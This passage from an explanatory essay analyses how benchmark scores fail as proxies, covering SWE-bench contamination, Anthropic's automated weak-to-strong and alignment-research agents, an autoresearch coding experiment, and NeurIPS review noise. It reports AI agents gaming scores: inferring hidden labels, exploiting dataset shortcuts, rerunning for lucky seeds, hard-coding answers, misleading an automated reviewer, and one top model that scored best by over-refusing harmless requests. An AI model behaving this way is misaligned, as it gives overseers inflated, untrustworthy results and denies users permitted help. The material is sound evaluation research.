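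On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points below the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on issues that take a person about 50 minutes, but a 50% chance of satisfying maintainers only on issues that take about 8 minutes. Maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. METR stresses that the models couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor could, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

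METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of the issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR did not choose the issues at random, and OpenAI audited only the tasks that o3 found hard. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's February audit recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and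 a panel of five engineers per task classed 249 as broken (34.1%).

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model's score of 80.3% means it passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests explain some of this, since the engineers judged that the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass. Where tests reject correct work, a model can pass only by guessing the hidden requirement or having seen it. It is unclear how much of the 57-point rise was real progress.

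### Classifying the failures

The table gives the closest type for each failure. These are interpretations, and the third column gives the observation that supports each.

| Failure | Closest type | Supporting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the test sample | Regressional | Top scores fall back on new problems of the same kind |
| Submitting only the best of many runs | Adversarial, through regressional error | The advantage disappears on a fresh test |
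| Harder or unfamiliar test problems | Extremal | Scores fall when the problems change, even without tuning |
| Training on test problems | Causal | The score falls when the task stays the same and its familiar details change |
| Tests that reject correct work | Regressional at ordinary scores, extremal near the ceiling | Above about 84%, extra points require passing flawed tests |
| Tests that accept unusable work | Probably causal | Maintainers accept human fixes more often than model patches that pass the same tests |

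Luck matters more on SWE-bench Verified because it has only 500 tasks. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 points, ten times ImageNet's. A company that tried 20 equally good versions of its system and submitted the best would gain up to about 3.3 points, more than half of the progress OpenAI reported for the six months before its audit. The gain would be smaller if the versions solved mostly the same tasks. Neither OpenAI audit measured how many unreported runs lie behind the published scores, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, selective submission raised them.

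Training a model on a benchmark's test problems raises its score without improving its ability. This is a causal Goodhart failure, unless the developer did it knowingly to impress customers, which would make it adversarial. A model's recall of the problems isn't enough to show whether the developer trained on them deliberately or collected public code carelessly.

The last row is the least certain. The failure is causal if models trained to pass tests take less care than human developers over the rest of the code, as in the earlier unit-test example. But the human fixes had already been through review, and maintainers may have recognized some of them.

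### Why one ranking held and the other did not

ImageNet's loss of 11 to 14 points affected models about equally, so it left their ranking intact. Contamination, however, can reorder models because it depends on what data each developer collected and when. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an extreme example from four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could recite 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with their answers. It had the highest average across 20 benchmarks, 85.2%, but came last with 68.6% when the researchers counted every recited question as wrong.

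That correction is harsh, because the model still correctly answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions it had not recited. It may have seen those questions too, or it may have been able to answer them without having seen them. Only new questions could show which. The reversal therefore shows that the published ranking is unreliable, but the corrected ranking may also be wrong.

ImageNet was also protected by its fixed training set, which was separate from the test images, so researchers mostly learned about the test set through scores. Its labels, such as "goldfish", were also easier to check than tests written for one particular patch. On SWE-bench, a model trained on public code could learn the answers without its developers intending it. Contamination is therefore probably the leading cause of unreliable comparisons between models on SWE-bench Verified, making causal Goodhart the main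 type of failure in those comparisons. The gap between passing the tests and satisfying maintainers seems to affect absolute scores more than contamination does, but the two estimates come from different models and can't be added.

By 2026, people did only part of the optimizing. They still chose the training data, the rewards and which results to publish. But an ImageNet researcher typically changed a design and read one score, while coding models picked up details of the tests during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two versions of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. While solving the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden test rules in 9 of 63 cases, and its predecessor did so in 1. The paper distinguishes such leaks from optimizing towards a benchmark without its test items, for example by training on similar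 problems. Gains from that kind of optimization can also fail to carry over to changed tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks.

In all these cases, people still decided what to try next. Anthropic's automated researchers, which work on a benchmark for training strong models with weak supervision, take over that decision too.

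## Anthropic's automated researchers and the weak-to-strong benchmark

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model spent five days on an open research problem with little human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that these agents scored 0.97, while two human researchers had scored 0.23. The paper also describes several ways the agents raised the score without making progress on the problem.

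### Weak-to-strong supervision and its score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, and their feedback will then contain mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation with two language models. A small model, the teacher, labels examples and gets many of them wrong. Researchers then train a larger model, the student, on these labels. If the student copies its teacher exactly, it will repeat the teacher's mistakes. But the student already knows a lot from its earlier training, so a good method might get it to infer the task from the faulty labels and do it better than the teacher.

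The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), measures how much better. It compares the student's accuracy with the teacher's accuracy and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy the larger model reaches when researchers train it on correct labels:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 65% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student with 70% accuracy has recovered 5 of the 15 missing points, so its PGR is 0.33. A student with 62% accuracy is worse than its teacher and has a PGR of −0.2. The score is a proxy for a method's research value, which is whether it would help people supervise stronger models in general, including untested models and tasks.

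Wen and colleagues used two open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. They set three tasks with two possible answers each: which of two chatbot replies people prefer, whether a mathematics solution is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and one out-of-distribution set, whose questions came from other sources or were harder. The agents could see the test questions but not the correct labels. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that returned the PGR.

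### Two researchers against nine agents

Each agent worked in its own computing environment, but the agents shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. On the chat task, the agents reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. A second team of nine without starting directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, and ended with a little under three times the human score.

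Two of the study's authors set the human score by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The comparison is uneven because the agents could invent new methods, combine old ones, and build on the researchers' code for those four. The agents also had more time. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. A human team with 800 hours and the same freedom might have scored far above 0.23, but the study didn't include one.

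Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited access to the scoring service turned their test set into a validation set, which is data that researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many scores on data that helped to select the winning method. They report no result for that method on chat data that the agents had never been scored on.

Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. Its researchers chose the task, set the human baseline and decided which of the agents' entries counted as cheating. They released the code and data, so others can check the work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic cautions that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because the problem has a single objective measure of success.

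### Lucky random seeds

Training a model involves random choices determined by a number called the seed, so the same method gives a slightly different model and score with each seed. Some agents trained with many seeds and kept the model that scored best. In an extreme case, an agent used the winning model to train the next generation of models, picked the luckiest of those, and repeated the process.

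Keeping the best seed is selection on a noisy measure, so it is closest to regressional Goodhart. In the example above, one point of accuracy corresponds to about 0.07 PGR. If the test set had 2,000 questions, sampling error alone would give the PGR a standard error of about 0.065. By a rough calculation, the highest score among 1,000 equally good models would then be about 0.21 too high by chance, which would turn a true 0.23 into 0.44. Luck in a single round of selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise to 0.97.

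Repeated selection could inflate the score further. A model trained on another model's answers tends to copy its predictions, probably including some that were right by chance, so each generation can keep some of the earlier lucky gains and add new ones. The best check would be to rerun the final method with new seeds on chat questions that had not been used to score any agent's submissions.

### Methods that depended on the data and the model

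Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods on the other two tasks, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before any training, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

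They then tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that Anthropic was selling. It improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both call the method the agents' best. The technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, and reports no Sonnet 4 test of the method that scored 0.97.

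The method combines the teacher's label with the student's own preference. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, varying the wording of the question and the order of the replies, and measures how strongly the student prefers one. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on that kind of example and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers reply A. If the student gives reply B a 90% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is 21%, so the method overrules the teacher. If the student gives B only a 55% chance, the combined probability for A is 66%, and the teacher's label stands. On the production data, the larger model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

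This fits the extremal type, because a relationship that held for one student and one dataset disappeared under new conditions. The classification is provisional, because Wen and colleagues suspect that their set-up was at fault. They had only asked Sonnet 4 for an immediate choice between A and B, and letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. They still conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

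There is also some evidence against the simplest form of overfitting, in which agents keep adding tricks that work on only one test. The agents' methods became more complex early in the search, but later the score kept rising while complexity stayed about the same.

### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution tests

On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so its method could mark solutions by comparing them with the majority answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would give the labels away. An agent grouped the solutions by the model that seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Agents also got the labels by writing and running tests for the code, without using the teacher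 or the student.

Running tests is a sensible way to check code, but weak-to-strong supervision is meant to prepare for tasks where people have no such check. A method that depends on one therefore does not help solve that problem. All three shortcuts raise the PGR without adding research value, which is causal failure.

Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts of this kind also scored well on the out-of-distribution questions, probably because those questions had different sources or difficulty levels but the researchers had built the sets of answers in the same way. If most attempts at a hard competition problem agree on the right answer, choosing the majority answer works as well there as on easier problems. An out-of-distribution test can detect extremal failure because it changes the conditions. Researchers would have to remove the information these shortcuts rely on to detect them, for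 example by showing only one solution to each problem.

Anthropic says that it found and disqualified the hacked entries. The researchers also ran the main search, which produced the 0.97, only on the chat task. That was the only one of the three tasks where they had found no easy hack. They used the other two to check whether methods carried over.

### Hidden labels and the scoring service

Some agents inferred the correct labels of a few test examples from the scores that the service returned. The direct effect was probably small, since Wen and colleagues describe agents doing this for five examples, and five labels in a test set of 2,000 could raise PGR by at most 0.02 in the earlier example. An agent that did this many times could raise its score much more.

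As with the teacher who alters grades, the failure is causal if the nine copies of Claude are only the researchers' tool, and adversarial if Claude pursues the score while the researchers want a useful method. The adversarial reading fits better because an agent has to understand how the service works to raise its score this way. It doesn't require the agents to be hostile, since the researchers had told them to raise the score.

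Limiting access to the proxy is one way to test for adversarial failure. Wen and colleagues report that capping submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. None of the researchers had predicted the hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

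### A second study with ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study also from Anthropic, closed several of these routes. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to stop one of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the facts). Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

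Each agent submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so it couldn't search them for patterns. Before training, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or a stronger model's outputs. The agents also had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers computed how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps would score 40%, and one that failed to improve on even one benchmark would score zero.

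The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on another benchmark for each behavior, which the agents had never seen, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Methods did better than the untrained models in almost all audits with Petri, an automated tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behavior from another over several turns. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

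These gains held up better on fresh tests than the April gains did, and using several benchmarks seems to be part of the reason. When a team optimized against only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data that a model processes), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. But it closed 69.4% on the benchmark held out in the main study, so that test alone would have made a narrow method look general. In a larger trial on disguised harmful requests, three teams each optimized against a single benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no average change on benchmarks they had not been optimized for.

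Scores were also less informative near the top of the ranking. On the Petri scale for deception, where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winning method 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each behavior. They say the pattern could reflect a limit to what the benchmarks can teach, a limit to what such small models can learn, or steady improvement that only looks flat. Under the first explanation, the failure would be extremal. Under the second, it would not be a Goodhart failure, because the models could not improve further.

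Some of the gains came with drawbacks that the score did not measure. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but their tests could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Accuracy at following detailed instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops were within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic nevertheless says in its account of the study that Claude improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities."

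A longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters shows the pressure on such limits more clearly. Twelve agents tried for a week to reduce ten kinds of harm together. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but failed a check because it refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model. The best model that passed scored 21.6, and it passed only narrowly. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed this check. A model can look safer by refusing more, even if it judges requests no better, so without the check the winner would probably have been a case of causal failure.

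### Cheating in the August study

Chen and colleagues had Claude models search the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), some of which involved more than one kind. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In ten, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden step. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, through a lucky rerun, and none was the method the researchers reported.

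Attempts to mislead the reviewer are the clearest adversarial behavior in either Anthropic study, because the agent knows the rule and hides that it is breaking it. The search may have missed some attempts, but Anthropic believes it caught most of them because the agents still tend to reveal such plans in their reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not hold for future models. Claude models were the researchers, the code reviewers, the Petri auditors and the judges of cheating, so any blind spot they share could affect all of these checks.

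The comparison with people was again uneven. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing its score. Each agent team's result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. On deception, the company's chart compares 85% for the agents, averaged over the best methods of several runs, with 20% for people, averaged over six proposals.

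Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimizing the audit score itself here, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

### Generalizers and metric-maximizers

An experiment from outside Anthropic shows how much can depend on what the agents can see. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each had to write a program that finds which verses of the Quran appear in an error-prone speech transcript and splits the transcript by verse. The score was the sum of three error rates, for wrong verses, wrongly divided words,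 and recordings without recitation that the program failed to reject. Lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

In the first study, the agents optimized against all 258 recordings, and the report on each failed case included the correct answer. Codex's error was about a tenth of Claude Code's, partly because Codex wrote the answers to particular recordings into its programs, which the instructions didn't forbid. Its three programs contained 41, 39 and 19 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. After 13 experiments, when Claude Code had stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, and it gained most of its final lead afterwards.

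For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues let the agents optimize on 151 recordings and kept 107 hidden for a final test. They told both agents about the hidden recordings, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex's programs then contained no memorized answers. The table shows the average error over three runs.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex |
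|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, hidden recordings, verse errors only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's worse result in the third row comes from a single mistake. The hidden set had only two recordings without recitation, and one Codex run failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to its error. On the verses themselves, Codex's programs did better than Claude Code's on new recordings, although the researchers had expected Codex's programs not to carry over. Codex's extra work on the visible recordings seems to have made no difference. One of its programs replaced a system that people had developed by hand over months. The new program's error on the hidden recordings was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old system. The researchers chose that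 program using the hidden scores, so 0.079 slightly understates its error.

Memorizing answers is a causal failure, or an adversarial one if Codex counts as a participant with its own goal. Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things between the studies, so they can't say which change stopped the memorizing. They call the two patterns "generalizer" and "metric-maximizer" but stress that the labels describe the programs in this experiment, not lasting traits of the agents. Anthropic's studies support that caution, since Claude models exploited the scoring in those studies but didn't memorize answers in this experiment. The agents also used information that nobody had meant to give them. One Codex run read another run's unfinished solution through shared files, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. The researchers discarded and repeated the affected runs.

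### The leading type before and after human checks

In automated benchmark work, causal failure is probably the main kind until people inspect the results. This is an interpretation of a few experiments in which no one measured the true value of the methods. The evidence is that shortcuts made two of the three weak-to-strong tasks unsuitable for the main search, refusing more produced the top score in the 32-billion-parameter run, and Codex gained much of its lead in the first study by writing in answers. In many of these cases the agent knew how the scoring worked, so the failures are also adversarial if one counts the agent as a separate party, though the mechanism is the same.

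Once researchers have removed the shortcuts, extremal failure is the most likely to account for the largest share of what remains. The top weak-to-strong method kept nearly all of its score on mathematics but only about half on coding, and another top method gave no measurable gain on Sonnet 4. Exploiting luck was the most common form of cheating in the August study, but it appears to add less than extremal failure, based on the calculation above.

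Human work on ImageNet had a different mix of failures, and neither luck nor tuning to the test set did much damage. SWE-bench is closer to the automated cases because its main problem was contamination. But the models tested on SWE-bench had mostly absorbed the answers during training, while the weak-to-strong agents found new ways to raise their scores within days, during the research itself. A human group could also have found the majority-answer shortcut, but it would have had little reason to use it, because colleagues reading the paper would see at once that the method didn't use the teacher.

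A new test set was enough to show that the ImageNet gains were real, but a shortcut based on the majority answer would also work on new mathematics problems, so someone has to read the method to catch it. Wen and colleagues say that this took them far less time than inventing the methods would have, though they expect future ideas to be harder to verify. Researchers elsewhere already find this difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produces a couple of hundred jargon-heavy code submissions, and that people who look through them often come away with wrong impressions. It also reports that agents sometimes cheat brazenly when told to raise a score, and that it is hard to predict when they will.

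All of these tasks were scored automatically. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. They write that automated research on such tasks could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

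## The NeurIPS experiments on agreement between human reviewers

When no program can score a piece of research, the first measure of its value is usually the opinion of a few reviewers. The best evidence on how much that opinion depends on luck comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

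### One paper, two committees

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 program, randomly divided their reviewers into two committees for 10% of the submissions. The committees made opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the 2021 experiment, which they ran as program chairs. They picked 10% of submissions at random and gave each one twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs, who lead the discussion of a paper and recommend a decision. They split the reviewers and area chairs at random between two copies of the paper. Each paper's authors knew about both copies and answered each set of reviews separately, but the reviewers and area chairs did not know that a second copy existed. The results cover 882 papers, including 118 that were withdrawn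 by their authors after seeing the reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 | Random decisions at the 2021 acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

Each of the first two rows can be calculated from the other using the acceptance rate. If the committees disagree on a share d of papers and each accepts a share a, then each committee accepts some papers that the other rejects, and these make up d/2 of the total. The share of a committee's acceptances that the other reverses is therefore d/(2a), which for 2021 is 0.230/0.454, or 51%. The machine-learning researcher John Langford, writing for Communications of the ACM soon after the first experiment, put the 2014 figure at about 60% because he used the conference's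 overall acceptance rate of 22%, but the two committees had accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers.

Many of the disagreements were close calls. The 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16% if a paper counts as agreement when one committee was willing to move it across the line between acceptance and rejection. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the area chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45% and preferred the other one in 7%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

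The two committees agreed least on which papers to highlight. One chose 29 for spotlight or oral presentations and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. Stricter selection explains part of this. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, a simulation study of conference reviewing, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) estimate from the 2021 data that picking the same number of papers by average reviewer score would have reproduced about 25% of the list. The chairs' choices reproduced about 11%, perhaps because they also considered things like interest to a broad audience.

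### How much of a score is noise

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, divided the variance of reviewers' scores from 2014 into three parts. Quality that reviewers agreed on accounted for 1.28. Differences in reviewers' generosity, which the chairs could estimate and correct for, accounted for 0.24. The remaining 1.27 came from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers, so about half the variance in corrected scores was subjective.

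Suppose quality and reviewer noise each have variance 1, and one reviewer gives a paper a score two standard deviations above average. The score is then 2√2 ≈ 2.83 above average, and by the regressional formula the paper's expected quality is half of that, 1.41. The score is in about the top 2% of scores, but a paper of the expected quality would be only in about the top 8% of papers.

Averaging three independent reviews should cut the noise variance to a third. Expected quality would then be 1.73, and the average scores of two committees would have a correlation of 0.75. The 2014 committees' averages had a correlation of only 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee probably influenced one another, so some of the agreement attributed to quality may have come from this influence. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, describes this problem with scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning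 conference, where reviewers can change their scores after discussion.

Arbuzov and colleagues match the observed correlation of 0.55 by giving each review a noise variance of 2.45. If a committee of three reviewers scores a paper two standard deviations above the mean, the paper's expected quality is 1.48 standard deviations above the mean. A second committee would score it 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on average, and would have a 31% chance of rejecting it. The model defines quality as whatever all readers' judgments share, so a taste common to every reviewer counts as quality even if it is mistaken.

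Some of the noise comes from what each reviewer happens to notice. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, broke the 2021 reviews down into individual claims. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that the whole pool of suitable reviewers would raise. Only 34% of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee. A language model judged that the reviewed paper clearly refuted 18% of the concrete criticisms, although some of the refuting material may have been added after review.

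Newer evidence suggests a similar amount of noise. Huang analyzed 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 and attributed 38% to 58% of the variance in scores to paper quality, depending on the year. Simulated pairs of committees disagreed on about 20% to 25% of papers. This is probably an underestimate, because the same method, assuming four reviewers per committee, gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the actual figure was 26.6% excluding withdrawn papers. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) had reported that ICLR decisions were becoming less reproducible, but Huang found no robust trend through 2025. NeurIPS submissions, meanwhile, rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026.

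Conferences could remove some of this noise by adding reviews, but that would take much more of reviewers' time. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, going from three to eight full reviews raises the acceptance chance of a paper in the top 3% to 10% from 74% to 90%. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated a paper's expected review score more accurately by adjusting the raw scores to fit authors' rankings of their own submissions. Liu and colleagues gave 20 participants a checklist of common criticisms, which brought the participants' rankings closer to those of the 2021 conference, but they warn that a shared checklist can also introduce a shared bias.

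### Resubmitting a mediocre paper

When an author sends a rejected paper to another conference, the new reviewers' scores have a new random error. The table uses the noise estimate of Arbuzov and colleagues. It assumes that every conference assigns three reviewers to each paper and accepts papers that score in the top 24.5% of an ordinary pool, that the paper doesn't change between submissions, and that each committee is independent.

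| Quality of the paper | Accepted on one try | Within two tries | Within four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Average | 15% | 28% | 48% |
| One standard deviation above average | 53% | 78% | 95% |

An average paper has about a 50% chance of being accepted within four submissions. Resubmitting is the same best-of-n selection as in the reward-model experiments, except that the author selects among committees' decisions on the same paper. It does little for a very weak paper, because a committee would have to make a much larger error to accept it.

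In the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers the other rejected, which gives an estimate of how often a second try succeeds. Real resubmissions may do better because authors revise in response to reviews. They may also do worse, since *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) cites evidence that novice reviewers penalize resubmitted papers.

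How far this lowers the standard depends on how persistent authors are. In the formal model of *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023), authors keep submitting a paper until a conference accepts it if its chance per round is above a certain level, and otherwise never submit it. If that level is 10%, then with the noise assumed in the table and a fixed bar for acceptance, the best 59% of papers would all eventually get in, even though each conference aims to accept only about a quarter. Authors may also be more persistent than their real chances justify. In a 2021 survey, authors' median estimate of their papers' chance of acceptance was about 70%, while the actual rate was about 26%.

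Liu and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which too many submissions overload reviewers, reviews become noisier, and the noise gives authors more reason to submit weak papers. The flat trend that Huang found suggests that reviews had not become much noisier by 2025.

### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with later citations, since two committees can agree and both be wrong. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers and 0.22 among 680 rejected papers that they could trace. This could mean that reviewers recognize weak papers but can't rank strong ones, which would be a sign of extremal failure.

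Much of the difference arises because accepted papers all have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one variable covers a narrow range. If scores and citations are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.22 among the lower three-quarters of papers implies one of about 0.15 among the top quarter, even though the underlying relationship is the same. With around 400 accepted papers, the standard error is about 0.05, so the observed correlation of 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15. This is weak evidence that scores track citations less well among the top papers.

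A newer study, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), doesn't show the same pattern. It covered researchers who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and compared the citations of each researcher's highest- and lowest-scored papers over 16 months. Among accepted papers, the highest-scored averaged 25.6 citations and the lowest-scored 17.6. Among rejected papers, the averages were 10.0 and 9.2. Neither difference was statistically significant.

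The authors' own rankings predicted citations better. Accepted papers that authors ranked first averaged 27.4 citations, compared with 13.8 for those they ranked last, and the ratio was similar among rejected papers. This may be because authors know their work better than reviewers do. They may also promote their favorite papers more, although the result held when Su and colleagues controlled for self-citations and for how early a preprint appeared.

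### Polish, complexity and claimed records

If reviewers everywhere reward the same superficial features, two committees will agree on a paper's merits for bad reasons. An author could then raise the score by adding those features, which would be causal failure. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, thought that reviewers created bad incentives of this kind. In their view, a paper that improves performance with one simple idea and reports two negative results deserves a better review than a paper that combines three ideas for the same improvement and reports no ablations. They suggest that reviewers ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?"

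Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, measured one such bias in 124,615 human reviews of ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025. The main measure of complexity was the number of long, non-technical words in an abstract. A change over time could come from the reviewers or from the papers, so Zheng compared the human scores with machine reviews of the same papers. One family of language models wrote all the machine reviews in early 2025, using the same prompt.

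In 2018–2020, human reviewers scored a paper at the 90th percentile for complex wording 0.075 standard deviations higher than one at the median. In 2023–2025, the difference was 0.002, while the machine reviewers' preference hardly changed. Human reviewers continued to reward varied sentence length, by about 0.05 standard deviations. Zheng suggests that they gave less credit for elaborate wording once language models had made it easy to produce, but a change in taste would produce the same pattern.

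These effects are small next to the noise. All the writing features together explained about 2% of the variance in scores in 2018 and 0.2% in 2025. If the early preference for complex wording was causal, an abstract at the 90th percentile for complexity would have raised an average paper's chance of acceptance from 15% to 19% under the earlier assumptions. Submitting the paper to a second conference without changing the abstract would have raised it to 28%.

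Zheng didn't alter any abstracts, so longer words may not have caused the preference. Better researchers may have used longer words. The study also covers only abstracts, so it can't show whether reviewers reward complicated methods or heavy mathematics.

The evidence that reviewers favor claims of state-of-the-art results is even weaker. Su and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers focus on small gains in accuracy, such as a rise from 91% to 92%, but they did not measure this. Zheng tried to count hype words and numerical results, then withdrew the findings because the word list had mostly matched ordinary vocabulary and the number search had matched model names. Reviewers may well favor such claims, but a claimed record is also real evidence of progress when the benchmark is sound. Testing whether reviewers respond to the claim itself would require showing them versions of the same paper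 with and without it.

Other shared errors are outside an author's control. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* argues that the same score can mean different things in different fields. *An Open Review of OpenReview* found strong evidence that authors' affiliations with famous institutions influenced area chairs' decisions. A second committee from the same field would tend to repeat both errors, so the NeurIPS experiments can't detect them.

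### Imprecision in one review, failure over many

Regressional Goodhart is probably the main type of Goodhart failure among human authors and reviewers. This is an interpretation, but the NeurIPS experiments come close to testing for it, because they measured the same papers twice with nearly independent errors. About half of the variance in a single score was noise, while the one presentation bias that has been carefully measured explained 2% or less. The main uncertainty is the size of the errors that all reviewers share, though these would have to be very large to match the noise.

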